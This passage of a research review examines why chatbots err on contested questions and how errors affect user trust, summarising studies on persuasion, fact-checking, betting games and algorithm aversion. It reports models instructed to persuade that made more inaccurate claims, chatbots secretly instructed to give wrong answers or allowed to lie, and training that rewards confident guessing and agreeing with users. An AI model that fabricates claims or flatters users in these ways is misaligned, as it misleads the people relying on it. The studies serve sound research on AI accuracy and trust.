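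Human raters may add to the incentive to guess. Many developers train models on people's judgements of which of two replies is better. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so a convincing made-up answer can score higher than an admission that the model doesn't know. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* adds that raters favour replies that agree with them. On a contested question, this preference could reward a model for taking the user's side.

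None of this work measures how many of a deployed chatbot's errors come from guessing. Developers don't publish enough about their training for outsiders to work it out, and a chatbot that searches the web relies less on memory than a model answering SimpleQA without search.

Guessing explains some errors on contested questions better than others. The claim that vaccines cause autism and its refutation both appear many times in training data, so a model doesn't have to guess about it. Kalai and colleagues note that post-training already reduces common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. The incentive to guess is a more plausible cause of wrong dates, misattributed quotes and invented references in otherwise sound answers. The Brennan Center found this pattern when it challenged chatbots with election conspiracy theories.

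Comparing two answers would do little to catch planted stories, because a model that searches twice and finds the same false pages will give the same false answer twice.

### Persuasion and accuracy

People sometimes want a chatbot to argue a case on a political issue rather than look up a fact. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), published in Science, measured what makes such arguments persuasive and how accurate they are. It reports three experiments with 76,977 UK adults, run between December 2024 and May 2025.

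Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 language models instructed to change their minds, and then rated it again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared these participants with a control group that had no such conversation. Across 707 issues, they varied the model, its training and its instructions, such as to tell stories, appeal to the person's moral values, or present facts and evidence.

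A version of GPT-4o with web search then scored 466,769 of the models' claims for accuracy. Two professional fact-checkers scored a sample of 198 messages, and their ratings correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.84. The researchers counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50 out of 100, and 81% of claims did. A half-true claim could count as accurate, so the remaining 19% is not directly comparable with the error rates in chatbot audits.

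Instructing models to use facts and evidence shifted opinion most, by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when they were told only to be as persuasive as possible. It also made the most persuasive models less accurate. With this instruction, 62% of claims from GPT-4o's March 2025 version were accurate, compared with 78% with the other instructions. For GPT-4.5, the figures were 56% and 70% in one experiment, and 72% and 82% in another.

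GPT-4o also made more claims when asked for facts, with more than 25 per conversation compared with fewer than 10 otherwise. At those accuracy rates, a participant would have seen about ten inaccurate claims instead of about two.

Training had similar effects. In one method, a second model predicted which of at least 12 possible replies would be most persuasive, and the chatbot sent that one. This made open models 2.3 points more persuasive and reduced their share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. The March 2025 release of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 release, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. OpenAI has not disclosed enough about the training to explain the difference. In the most persuasive conditions, 29.7% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16.0% on average.

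The false claims do not seem to have been what persuaded people. When the researchers told a Llama model to use made-up information, its inaccurate claims increased by 2.5 points but its persuasiveness did not increase. Across all conditions, the number of inaccurate claims made no detectable difference to persuasiveness once the total number of claims was taken into account. A likely explanation is that people are persuaded by a large number of apparent facts, and a model pressed to supply more of them includes weaker ones.

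Models do not always have to trade accuracy for persuasiveness. Training open models to imitate successful conversations raised their accuracy by 4.9 points with no significant change in persuasiveness. In Costello's experiments on conspiracy theories, GPT-4o was about as effective at debunking when told to argue truthfully as it was without that instruction.

Hackenburg and colleagues instructed all the models to persuade, so their results can't show how often a chatbot is wrong when someone asks a neutral question. The results apply most directly to campaigns that use chatbots and to users who ask for the best case for one side. They may also matter for ordinary answers if developers train models on the preferences of people who like convincing replies.

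### Whether disagreement itself causes errors

A chatbot can guess a date or fail to find the right page even on a subject that nobody argues about. No study appears to have compared pairs of questions that are equally recent, equally well covered and neutrally worded, and that differ only in whether people disagree about the answer. Researchers would need that comparison to find out whether contested questions are harder in themselves.

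The closest available evidence gives little reason to think that public disagreement alone raises the error rate. The Stanford models did worse on local, transport and education news, which are seldom the most disputed topics. In the election and health audits, chatbots did better on familiar election falsehoods than on voting rules, and better on vaccines than on athletic performance. These results loosely support the same conclusion, though the election figures measure different kinds of error.

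Disagreement makes some causes of error more common. People plant false stories to influence elections and wars. Users ask loaded questions about subjects on which they already have a view, and are more likely to want one-sided arguments. A comparison that matched contested and uncontested questions on these factors would remove their influence, so it might show no effect of disagreement even if contested questions produced more errors in everyday use.

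Unsettled evidence directly creates a risk of error, because a chatbot can wrongly present an open question as settled. This can happen with a question about the effect of the minimum wage, but not with one about a train timetable.

Suzgun and colleagues have released their questions and the chatbots' answers, so other researchers could label each question as contested or not and compare error rates within the same topic and language. This would be an easy first test of whether public disagreement contributes to errors. It would be of little use for studying false certainty, because every question in the set has a single correct answer.

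## Whether users notice the errors

An error can lower a user's trust only if the user notices it or hears about it from someone else. Pew Research Center's *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT* describes an August 2025 survey of 5,153 US adults, a quarter of whom got news from chatbots, most of them rarely. About half of these users said they at least sometimes saw news there that they thought was inaccurate, including 16% who saw it often or extremely often. 22% said this happened rarely or never.

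These answers describe what people believe to be errors, so they leave out errors that readers missed and include correct statements that readers wrongly rejected. Only 24% of users found it easy to tell what was true in chatbot news, while a third found it difficult and 42% weren't sure.

Most users have probably seen a serious error, whether or not they recognised it. The EBU's journalists found significant accuracy problems in a fifth of chatbots' news answers. At that rate, someone who reads ten answers has about a 90% chance of seeing at least one with such a problem.

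### Who checks

Yazan and colleagues ran an experiment in which 199 people could easily check a chatbot's answers. The chatbot was wrong on three of the six questions. Each question page showed the chatbot's answer and a button that opened a Google search for the question. Participants could also use any other website or chatbot, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

Whether participants checked an answer depended mostly on their habits and little on the question. Eighty-two opened at least one ordinary web page for each of the six questions, 63 opened none, and only 54 checked some answers but not others. Participants were no more likely to check when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right, so wrong answers did not seem to arouse suspicion. Those who trusted chatbots more were less likely to look elsewhere and more likely to ask the same chatbot further questions.

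In the study, 87% of participants used a fact-checking tool at least once. This figure is generous because it counts messaging the chatbot that had given the answer. Hardly any participants followed the chatbot's own links, which made up about 1% of the ordinary web pages they opened.

Participants who visited more ordinary websites were not measurably more accurate, probably in part because of the choice of questions. The researchers wrote most of them around topics on which sources conflict, and used the most common misleading search result as the chatbot's wrong answer. One question asked when a country first recognised internet access as a basic human right. The chatbot's wrong answer was 2000, when Estonia created a legal basis for it, and the official answer was 2009, when France recognised the right. A participant who looked this up could easily have found pages supporting 2000. People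 who look up any contested claim face the same difficulty, since a search may return pages on both sides.

Participants who consulted other AI tools got more questions right. But individual participants did no better on the questions where they opened more AI pages, so the advantage may come from the kind of people who use several tools.

Most people who started the survey left when they learned about the browser extension. Those who stayed knew that the researchers could see which pages they visited, and they earned a small bonus for accuracy. People probably check less in everyday use.

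### How often people accept wrong answers

Yazan and colleagues' regression results imply that a typical participant had about a 35% chance of accepting a wrong answer from the neutral chatbot and about a 53% chance with the warm one. These estimates are uncertain, with a range of roughly 20% to 55% for the neutral version. Few participants seem to have been aware of the warm tone's effect. Only seven mentioned the tone when they explained how they decided whether to trust an answer, and four of those treated it as a reason to distrust the chatbot.

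In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) found that people accepted wrong answers much more often. They gave 359 people seven puzzles from a test in which each question has a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

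In this experiment, 121 people worked on puzzles alone and 238 could ask a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation. Participants with access to the chatbot consulted it on just over half the puzzles. When they did, they followed correct advice 92.7% of the time and faulty advice 79.8% of the time. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny.

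The 79.8% figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because the faulty advice was the same wrong answer that people tend to reach by themselves. Participants without AI got only 45.8% of the puzzles right, so many who "followed" the faulty advice would have given that answer anyway. The change in accuracy is a better measure. People with access to the chatbot got 71.0% right when its advice was correct and 31.5% right when it was faulty, so the faulty advice lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points compared with working alone. These averages include people who had access to the chatbot but did not consult it.

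Access to the chatbot also made participants more confident in their answers (77% on average, compared with 65% for those who worked alone), although about half the chatbot's advice was wrong. Participants who happened to get more faulty advice were not significantly less confident.

People rejected more faulty advice when they received payments and feedback. In another of Shaw and Nave's experiments, with 450 participants, one group earned 20 cents for each correct answer, plus entry into a lottery, and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. This group rejected 42.3% of the faulty advice they received, compared with 20.0% in the group without payments or feedback. The experiment can't show whether the money or the feedback caused the improvement, and even the group that received both accepted faulty advice more often than not.

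Users rarely get feedback showing that an answer to a contested question was wrong. A voter who arrives at a closed polling station learns that the chatbot was wrong, but someone who reads a false casualty figure may never find out. Factual errors are also harder to detect than faulty arithmetic. A reader can check the answer to the bat-and-ball problem by adding two numbers, but can't tell from a sentence about a court ruling that the date is wrong.

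### Which errors people notice

Users notice some errors more easily than others. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people an image, a short description of a social situation, and an AI model's step-by-step reasoning about whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. The researchers left some of the reasoning intact and altered the rest by removing a necessary step, adding a contradiction or inserting an invented detail. They then asked participants whether the reasoning contained an error and how much they would trust the system to make similar judgements.

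| Reasoning shown | Readers who reported an error | Average trust (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| No flaw | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |

Among people who read flawed reasoning, those who noticed the flaw gave the model an average trust score of 1.99. Those who missed it gave 3.12, almost the same as people who read reasoning with no flaw. This is the clearest support for the idea that people must notice an error before it can lower their trust. It is not proof, because the researchers could not control who noticed the flaw, and people who already distrusted AI may have been quicker to report an error.

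Readers were worst at noticing missing steps. When a step was missing, 39.4% reported an error, but some of them were probably right by luck, since 15.5% of readers reported an error even in sound reasoning. If readers who saw nothing wrong still reported an error 15.5% of the time, only about 28% noticed the missing step. Missing steps were also the most common flaw the researchers found in unaltered reasoning from six AI models.

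Confident wording made readers less critical. They reported an error 40.5% of the time when the reasoning used phrases like "without doubt", and 50.4% when it used words like "might" and "perhaps". Their trust in the model barely differed between the two.

The researchers measured all these detection rates by asking people whether there was an error. Chatbot users get no such prompt in everyday use, so they are likely to notice a smaller share of errors.

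### What unnoticed errors do

An error that nobody notices can still change what people believe. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023), DeVerna, Yan and colleagues showed 2,159 Americans 40 real political headlines, half of them true. Some participants saw a fact check by ChatGPT 3.5 under each headline, some saw fact checks written by people, and some saw none. Part of each group said whether they believed the headlines, and the rest said whether they would share them.

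ChatGPT correctly identified 18 of the 20 false headlines, but it labelled four true headlines false and was unsure about 13 others. Belief in the four mislabelled headlines was 12.75 percentage points lower among people who saw ChatGPT's fact checks than among those who saw none. Belief in the two false headlines that ChatGPT was unsure about was 9 points higher, perhaps because readers took the uncertainty as a sign that the story might be true.

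Overall, ChatGPT's fact checks did not significantly change how well people told true headlines from false ones. The human fact checks widened the gap between belief in true and false headlines by 18 points, mainly by raising belief in the true ones.

ChatGPT 3.5 is an old model, and it often replied that it had no information about a recent event. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) reports a similar test using GPT-5.1 with live web search. The 705 participants rated how much they trusted each headline on a five-point scale, asked a chatbot about it and then rated it again. The chatbots gave the right verdict on 80% to 91% of headlines, depending on the version and whether the headline was true.

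The newer model made fewer mistakes on true headlines, but its mistakes still changed people's minds. Trust in a true headline fell by about one point when a chatbot wrongly called it false, and rose by about the same amount when a chatbot correctly called it true. Mistakes about false headlines had less effect, raising trust by only 0.27 to 0.45 points when a chatbot called them true. However, the wrong verdicts were not randomly distributed across headlines, and a headline that is hard for a chatbot to verify may also be easy for a reader to doubt.

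In both experiments, a chatbot's mistake lowered people's belief in a true headline. Trust in the chatbot can rise at the same time, because a reader who wrongly concludes that a true story is fake may think better of the chatbot for exposing it. In Costello's experiment on conspiracy theories, participants trusted AI more after GPT-4o had misled them. Only someone who already knows that the headline is true, or finds out later, has a reason to trust the chatbot less.

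### Correct answers mistaken for errors

Users can also see an error where there is none. This is especially likely on contested questions, because a correct answer contradicts what many people believe. Someone convinced that vaccines cause autism may conclude that a chatbot is wrong when it correctly says they don't. They could then trust it less, just as if it had made a real error.

He and colleagues designed their experiment partly to test how people react to corrections from a source on the other political side. They built a left-leaning chatbot that searched outlets such as The Guardian and MSNBC, and a right-leaning one that searched outlets such as Fox News and Breitbart. In the first of two experiments, each participant used both chatbots.

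Partisans mostly accepted correct verdicts, even from a chatbot on the other political side. They came to trust true headlines more and false ones less. The main exception was that trust in true headlines politically distant from the participant's own views rose less when the chatbot also seemed politically distant than when it seemed closer to the middle. The difference was modest, and the researchers found nothing similar for false headlines.

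The researchers measured participants' trust in the headlines but did not ask them whether each verdict was right. If a participant dismissed a correct verdict as an error, the results would show only that their rating hardly changed. Quite a few participants could have done this without it being apparent from the average shifts.

When participants in the second experiment could choose a chatbot, 89% of liberals chose the left-leaning one and 64% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one. People who make the same choice in everyday life will get fewer answers from a source they regard as hostile, so they may have fewer occasions to reject a correct answer.

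A chatbot's reputation can make people resist the same information. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), the study in which ChatGPT argued for the consensus among academic economists, involved 2,144 Americans whose views differed from that consensus. Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT was biased against their party. One version of this warning included a photo of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from the opposing party. The warning made participants 28% less responsive to ChatGPT's arguments, though most of the persuasive effect remained. The researchers assigned the messages at random and gave ChatGPT the same instructions in every group, so the difference came from what people thought of the source.

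People also reject correct answers for reasons unrelated to politics. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, the best predictor of rejecting a correct answer was a belief that the question was too hard for the chatbot. The odds of accepting a correct answer fell by almost 80% when perceived difficulty rose by one standard deviation, or about two points on a seven-point scale. The same belief helped participants reject wrong answers, but they were poor judges of when to doubt the chatbot. One participant wrote that chatbots "were mostly wrong", although the chatbot had answered half the questions correctly.

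People are similarly inclined to doubt news in general. He and colleagues cite a meta-analysis, *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, which found that people are better at recognising false news as false than true news as true.

False alarms could keep trust low even as chatbots improve. If 10 of every 100 answers contained an invented detail, and readers performed as they did in the study by Park and colleagues, they would notice about 7 of the 10 errors and wrongly suspect about 14 of the 90 correct answers. Two-thirds of the answers they suspected would therefore be correct. If developers then cut the number of wrong answers from 10 to 2, a drop of four-fifths, the number of answers readers suspected would fall by only about a fifth, from 21 to 16 or 17. False alarms are probably less common when nobody asks readers to look for errors, but on contested questions, readers who dislike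 a correct answer have an extra reason to suspect it.

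## Whether a noticed error lowers trust in correct answers

The third premise of the argument is that noticed errors also lower trust in correct answers. Researchers sometimes state this as fact. *AI-Generated Content in Cross-Domain Applications* (2025), a review, warns that small errors can lead to "spillover skepticism toward otherwise correct content". The experimental evidence is strongest when an AI system errs repeatedly and someone tells users that it was wrong. A single error often has little measurable effect, and no published experiment appears to have tested the premise with real errors on political or health questions.

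### How far trust should fall

If users trust the next answer less after noticing an error, they do so whether or not that answer is correct, because they can rarely tell in advance which answers are wrong. Some loss of trust is reasonable, because an error is evidence about how reliable the chatbot is.

The beta-binomial model, a standard statistical rule for updating an estimated proportion, can be used to estimate how much trust a user should lose after an error. Suppose a user expects a chatbot to be right 90% of the time, and is as sure of this as someone who has seen ten answers, nine of them correct. One error makes the count nine out of eleven, so the user should now expect 82%. After twenty more correct answers, the count is 29 out of 31, or 94%. A user who has seen a hundred answers, ninety of them correct, should still expect 89% after one more error.

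| | User with 10 past answers | User with 100 past answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before any error | 90% | 90% |
| After one error | 82% | 89% |
| After one error, then nine correct answers | 90% | 90% |
| After one error, then twenty correct answers | 94% | 91% |
| After five errors in a row | 60% | 86% |

Both users expected nine correct answers for every wrong one, so it takes nine correct answers to make up for one error and 45 to make up for five.

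The benchmark doesn't show whether 90% was a sensible expectation. If a chatbot gets about 80% of news questions right, roughly what the EBU's journalists found in 2025, a user whose trust falls from 90% to 80% has become better calibrated. Trust is too low only if it falls below 80% or stays down while correct answers accumulate. The benchmark also gives every answer equal weight as evidence about the next one, but an error about one vaccine is better evidence about other vaccine answers than about answers on election law.

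### Betting on the answers

Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, used a betting game to track people's trust in an AI system over 60 questions. For each question, participants saw the system's answer and its stated confidence, such as 91%. They bet up to 10 cents on whether the answer was right or wrong, then learned whether they had won.

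The AI system was simulated. It normally got 70% of the questions right, with a confidence of 45% to 85% when it was right and 20% to 55% when it was wrong. A participant who accepted every answer with a confidence above 45% and rejected the rest would have judged about 91% of the answers correctly. For one group, however, the system got all of questions 11 to 15 wrong, with a confidence of 70% to 100%, then returned to normal for the last 45 questions.

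This group bet 5 cents on average, compared with 7 cents in a control group that saw no such errors. Its members judged 78% of answers correctly, compared with 89% in the control group. After the errors, they earned about 4.0 cents per question and the control group earned 5.2, although the system was by then equally good for both. Another group instead saw five correct answers given with very low confidence, and its bets also fell, but by less.

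The researchers also varied the number of confidently wrong answers.

| Confidently wrong answers | Average bet, up to question 40 | Answers judged correctly | Average bet, after question 40 | Answers judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6¢ | 92% | 6.8¢ | 92% |
| 1 | 6.2¢ | 87% | 6.4¢ | 88% |
| 3 | 5.9¢ | 84% | 5.9¢ | 82% |
| 5 | 5.4¢ | 86% | 5.3¢ | 90% |
| 7 | 5.5¢ | 80% | 5.5¢ | 86% |
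| 9 | 5.6¢ | 72% | 5.8¢ | 84% |

One wrong answer had no statistically significant effect. The estimated drop was half a cent, compared with 1.4 cents after five wrong answers. This is weak evidence that people ignore a single error, because only about 300 people took part across all versions of the experiment and each group was small. The benchmark also predicts a small drop.

Participants departed most from the benchmark in how slowly their trust recovered. Someone who simply counted correct answers would have put the system's accuracy at 70% after ten questions, 47% after the five errors, and about 63% by question 50. The gap between this estimate and that of someone who saw no errors would have shrunk from a third to a tenth. But after question 40, the group that saw five errors was still betting 22% less than the control group, even though it had become almost as good at judging the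 answers.

However, bets measure trust imperfectly. Participants bet on their own verdicts, including verdicts that the system was wrong, and people who have just lost money five times in a row may become cautious about betting in general.

In another version, the researchers mixed trivia with maths and made the system confidently wrong in only one subject. Bets fell by 0.94 cents in that subject and by more than half as much, 0.53 cents, in the other. Some of this wider distrust is sensible, because a system that overstates its confidence in maths may well do the same in trivia.

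The experiment differs from ordinary chatbot use in ways that probably enlarge the effect. The researchers switched to fictional questions, such as which painting had turned up in a hidden vault in 2020, after participants looked up the answers to real ones. Participants could therefore judge an answer only by the stated confidence, which had already misled them. They also always learned immediately whether the system was right.

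### With and without feedback

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) used real language models to test how much that feedback matters. Participants answered 30 two-option questions on science, logic and probability, such as which way a helium balloon moves in a car that accelerates forward. They then discussed five of the questions with a model and could change their answer after each conversation.

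The researchers told the model which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, it argued for the correct answer always, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's original answer. The table shows how many participants adopted the model's answer in that last conversation.

| Experiment | Feedback after each answer | Model always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong |
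|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | Yes | 67% | Not tested | 21% |
| 3 | No | 38% | Not tested | 48% |
| 4 | Yes | 90% | 55% | Not tested |

The figures for experiment 3 are lower because the model was always wrong on the last question, which the participant had answered correctly and with great confidence.

When participants learned the correct answers, a bad record made them less likely to follow the model. Without feedback, the record made no significant difference. Participants in experiment 2 had some awareness of the errors. Asked how often each model was wrong, they gave the one that had always been right a lower rating than the other two (3.0 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.0 for both), but they followed all three equally. A vague impression that a chatbot makes mistakes may therefore not be enough to change whether people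 follow it.

Most of these percentages combine correct and incorrect advice, but the third premise concerns only correct advice. The published figures for experiment 1 imply that participants accepted correct advice in 15 of 16 cases after a perfect record, in 20 of 23 after a half-wrong record, and only about half the time after an all-wrong record. Acceptance of wrong advice fell from 96% after a perfect record to 71% after a half-wrong one. In these small samples, a half-wrong record made people more resistant to false claims without clearly making them much less likely to accept correct ones. Acceptance of correct advice dropped sharply only after an all-wrong record.

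In experiment 4, which used GPT-5, a half-wrong record lowered acceptance much more, by 35 percentage points. One likely reason is that participants had been about 90% confident in their original answers, whereas the last question in experiment 1 was the one they were least sure about. People need more trust in a chatbot to give up a firm view. Many people have firm views on contested questions, so errors could matter more there. But across both records, participants in experiment 4 accepted 78% of GPT-5's correct advice and 63% of its wrong advice, so some of the advice they rejected because of the half-wrong record was probably wrong.

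Trust also started high. In experiment 4, 83% of participants who disagreed with GPT-5 in the first conversation adopted its answer. A perfect record raised this only to 90%, an increase that was not statistically significant. Jones and colleagues conclude that people begin by trusting a model and lose that trust when they see evidence of errors, rather than gradually learning to trust it.

A model that is wrong half the time is much less accurate than the chatbots in most of the audits of elections and news. The researchers also told it to argue as persuasively as possible and allowed it to lie. None of the questions was politically contested, and Jones and colleagues point out that people may never get clear feedback on political matters.

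### Errors that no person would make

Two equally bad errors can affect trust differently. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) argue that people judge AI by standards that suit other people. Someone who can't add two small numbers is probably bad at algebra too, so failing at an easy task reveals more about a person than failing at a hard one. Dreyfuss and Raux use the term "human projection" for the habit of expecting language models to follow this pattern, which the models don't necessarily do.

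One study used 414 problems from an international school mathematics test. ChatGPT 3.5 solved 82% of them, compared with 67% for people, but it did no better on the problems people found easy than on the ones they found hard. Participants expected it to do better on the easy problems, and they lost more confidence in it after seeing it fail an easy problem than a hard one.

The researchers then showed 905 current or expecting parents some real failures by Dewey, a chatbot that gives parenting advice. Other parents had rated the failures in each pair as equally useless, but one misread the question in a way a person might, and the other in a way hardly anyone would. In the researchers' hypothetical example, a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy. Advice on where to install the seat is no help, but the misunderstanding is easy to follow, whereas advice on brands of baby food is baffling.

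The baffling failures reduced trust 75% more than the understandable ones. Afterwards, participants could choose a link to the chatbot or to parenting articles. Of those who saw baffling failures, 39% chose the chatbot, compared with 49% of those who saw understandable ones. Few people in either group went on to use it (1.3% and 3.3%, respectively).

Parents had rated a large majority of Dewey's answers as highly useful, so Dreyfuss and Raux regard the extra loss of trust as a mistake. This is debatable, because a parent might reasonably prefer a source whose failures are easy to foresee, even if it fails just as often. But the result shows that trust depends on more than how many errors people see and how useless the answers are.

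If the same holds for news, the errors that most damage a chatbot's reputation may not be the ones that most harm its users. Naming the late Pope Francis as the current pope looks absurd to anyone who follows the news. Giving an outdated deadline for fixing a ballot signature is a mistake an election worker could make, but a voter who relied on it could lose their vote.

Human projection can also make people trust AI too much. In another experiment, participants assigned 60 maths problems to either a person or an AI system. People solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI system solved 66% of each, so the best choice was to use the AI system only for the hard ones. After all 60 problems, 34% of participants still chose the AI system for both kinds when it had a name and a human-like manner, compared with 15% when the researchers presented it as an impersonal "black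 box".

### Which other answers an error affects

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 18,972 examples of how people generalise from one answer to another. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 sets of tasks on subjects such as law, literature and arithmetic.

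For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the answer to one did not change people's estimate for the other. To study the exceptions, the researchers trained a small language model to predict which pairs would lead to a revision. In line with common sense, it predicts that a wrong answer in chemistry is likely to change people's expectations for a question about metabolism, while a correct answer about a television sitcom is unlikely to change their expectations for arithmetic.

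The predicted chance of a revision was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a correct one. Both figures may be too high for ordinary pairs, because the researchers trained the model largely on pairs likely to produce revisions. The greater weight of errors is not necessarily a bias, because the benchmark can also give errors more weight. If a user expects 90% accuracy based on ten answers, the benchmark lowers that expectation by eight points after one error and raises it by only one point after one correct answer.

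These results seem to conflict with the betting experiment, in which distrust carried over between trivia and maths. The difference may be partly because participants in the betting experiment saw five errors and lost money on them, while those in the study by Vafa and colleagues saw a single answer. The bets also depended on the stated confidence, which worked the same way in both subjects, so a participant who stopped believing the percentages had reason to be wary in both.

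For contested questions, the pattern suggests that people who notice an error about one vaccine could lose trust in correct answers about other vaccines but mostly keep their trust in answers about the minimum wage. Repeated errors, or an error that seems to reveal a general fault such as false confidence, would lower trust on a wider range of topics.

### Judging machines more harshly than people

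"Algorithm aversion" is psychologists' term for judging an algorithm's mistakes more harshly than the same mistakes by people. The best-known evidence comes from five studies by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), which Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025) summarise in *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*. Participants predicted outcomes such as MBA students' performance or the number of airline passengers departing from each US state. Those who had seen an algorithm make mistakes became much less likely to rely on it than on a human forecaster, even when they had seen it outperform that person.

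Here, noticed errors led people to give up a source that was right more often than the alternative. Later work suggests that the effect depends on what people are used to. Tariq and colleagues described a college whose admissions reviewer, either a person or an algorithm, had missed 16 of 30 applicants who would go on to fail. Some participants read that people had traditionally done this job, and others that algorithms had. A second study used the same design for the quality control of loudspeakers. The table shows how many participants still recommended the reviewer that had made the mistakes.

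| Task | Usual choice | Recommended the person who erred | Recommended the algorithm that erred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions | People | 55% | 11% |
| Admissions | Algorithms | 18% | 19% |
| Loudspeakers | People | 48% | 6% |
| Loudspeakers | Algorithms | 7% | 31% |

When algorithms were the usual choice, the preference for people disappeared in one study and reversed in the other. Participants still rated the algorithm's mistakes as somewhat more serious. The scenarios were fictional, but the results suggest that people may become more forgiving of chatbots' errors as chatbots become a normal way to look things up.

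The experiments by Jones and colleagues are evidence against a general aversion to AI advice. In experiment 4, some participants talked to another person instead of GPT-5. Across all conversations, GPT-5 persuaded people of its answer 83% of the time, and the human advisers did so 65% of the time. Nearly everyone who talked to GPT-5 recognised it as an AI system.

Errors lowered acceptance of GPT-5's answers more than acceptance of human advisers' answers. Acceptance of GPT-5's answers was 90% when its record was perfect and 55% when half its earlier answers had been wrong. For human advisers, acceptance was 51% and 45%, a difference that could easily be chance. People seem to treat an AI system's record as a better guide to its next answer than a person's record is to theirs. GPT-5 with a half-wrong record was still at least as persuasive as a human adviser with the same record.

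### Serious errors and late errors

In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) examined which errors damage trust most. They asked 364 people to imagine working as military operators or social media moderators, and showed them how an AI system classified 14 images. In most groups the system made one mistake, always a false alarm about something harmless. The mistake was serious or minor, and came at the beginning, the end or a random point.

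On a scale from 1 to 5, trust averaged 3.03 in the groups assigned to serious mistakes and 3.27 in those assigned to minor ones. One participant wrote, "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one." Trust was lowest, at 2.72, when a serious mistake came last, compared with 3.35 when a minor mistake came last.

By the benchmark, the position of the mistake should not affect trust, because thirteen correct answers and one error make the same record in any order. Giving extra weight to the latest error is therefore a bias if the user only wants to know how often the system is right. The seriousness of an error is a better reason for caution, because it affects how much harm the next one might do.

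Comparisons between individual groups were statistically significant only in the military setting, and Freel and colleagues conclude that high stakes make people less forgiving. The evidence for this is thin, because the study found no significant overall difference between the two settings. Compared with no mistake, a serious final mistake lowered trust by 0.85 points in the military setting and by 0.55 in the social media setting. The system was also an image classifier, whose mistakes are easier to see than a false statement in a paragraph of text.

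An error could reduce trust more outside the laboratory. Participants in experiments have to continue to the end, so they see the correct answers that follow an early mistake. A chatbot user who spots an error can close the window and miss the correct answers that might have restored their trust.

### What users report

In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) surveyed 192 people, most of them in Germany and Switzerland, between December 2024 and January 2025. Of those who used language models, 49% said that hallucinations had not changed their trust, 20% reported a minor loss and 31% a significant one.

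The 49% doesn't measure how many people forgive errors, because about a third of the users had never knowingly encountered a hallucination or were unsure whether they had. Others had little trust to lose, including one who had been "very skeptical from the beginning". The 31% also has a problem, because the survey included an example of a hallucination. At least two people who reported a significant loss had apparently not known about hallucinations until they saw the example, and one of them wrote that they now felt insecure about every answer AI had ever given them.

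Many participants described adjusting their trust to the task. One trusted ChatGPT completely when it was acceptable to be wrong, but only "70-80%" when the answer had to be correct. Another had become a little suspicious but used it as much as before. Only two said they had cut back on using language models as a supporting tool. Ryser and colleagues conclude that hallucinations lead people to calibrate their trust rather than abandon it. The survey can't establish this, since nobody compared the participants' trust with the accuracy of the answers they received. The sample, which the researchers recruited partly through their university, may also be more aware of hallucinations than the general public.

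*Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of chatbot apologies, sorted people's reactions to different kinds of error. About 9% of reactions to factual errors expressed a complete or future loss of trust, compared with 18% of reactions to errors the researchers classed as hallucinations. Twice as many people called a factual error minor as called it major. Like the survey, this suggests that only a minority react with strong distrust, though what people say about one error may not predict how they treat the next correct answer.

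### Contested questions

None of these experiments shows what happens when users discover a real error about vaccines or an election. The closest one on a contested subject is *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, by Matthew DiGiuseppe and Joshua Robison, in which ChatGPT's corrections were less persuasive when participants were warned that it was biased against their party.

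The corrections addressed six mistaken economic beliefs, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control has the benefits its supporters expect. On a scale from 0 to 4, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points among people who saw no warning and by 0.86 among those who saw the strongest one. Of the people who saw no warning, 34% gave up the belief entirely, compared with 22% of those who saw the strongest warning.

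General trust in chatbots hardly changed, with the strongest warning lowering it by a tenth of a standard deviation. DiGiuseppe and Robison found no sign that the warning's effect depended on whether people already trusted AI. A correct answer can therefore lose much of its influence while users' overall opinion of chatbots stays about the same, and a survey about trust in AI would largely miss this.

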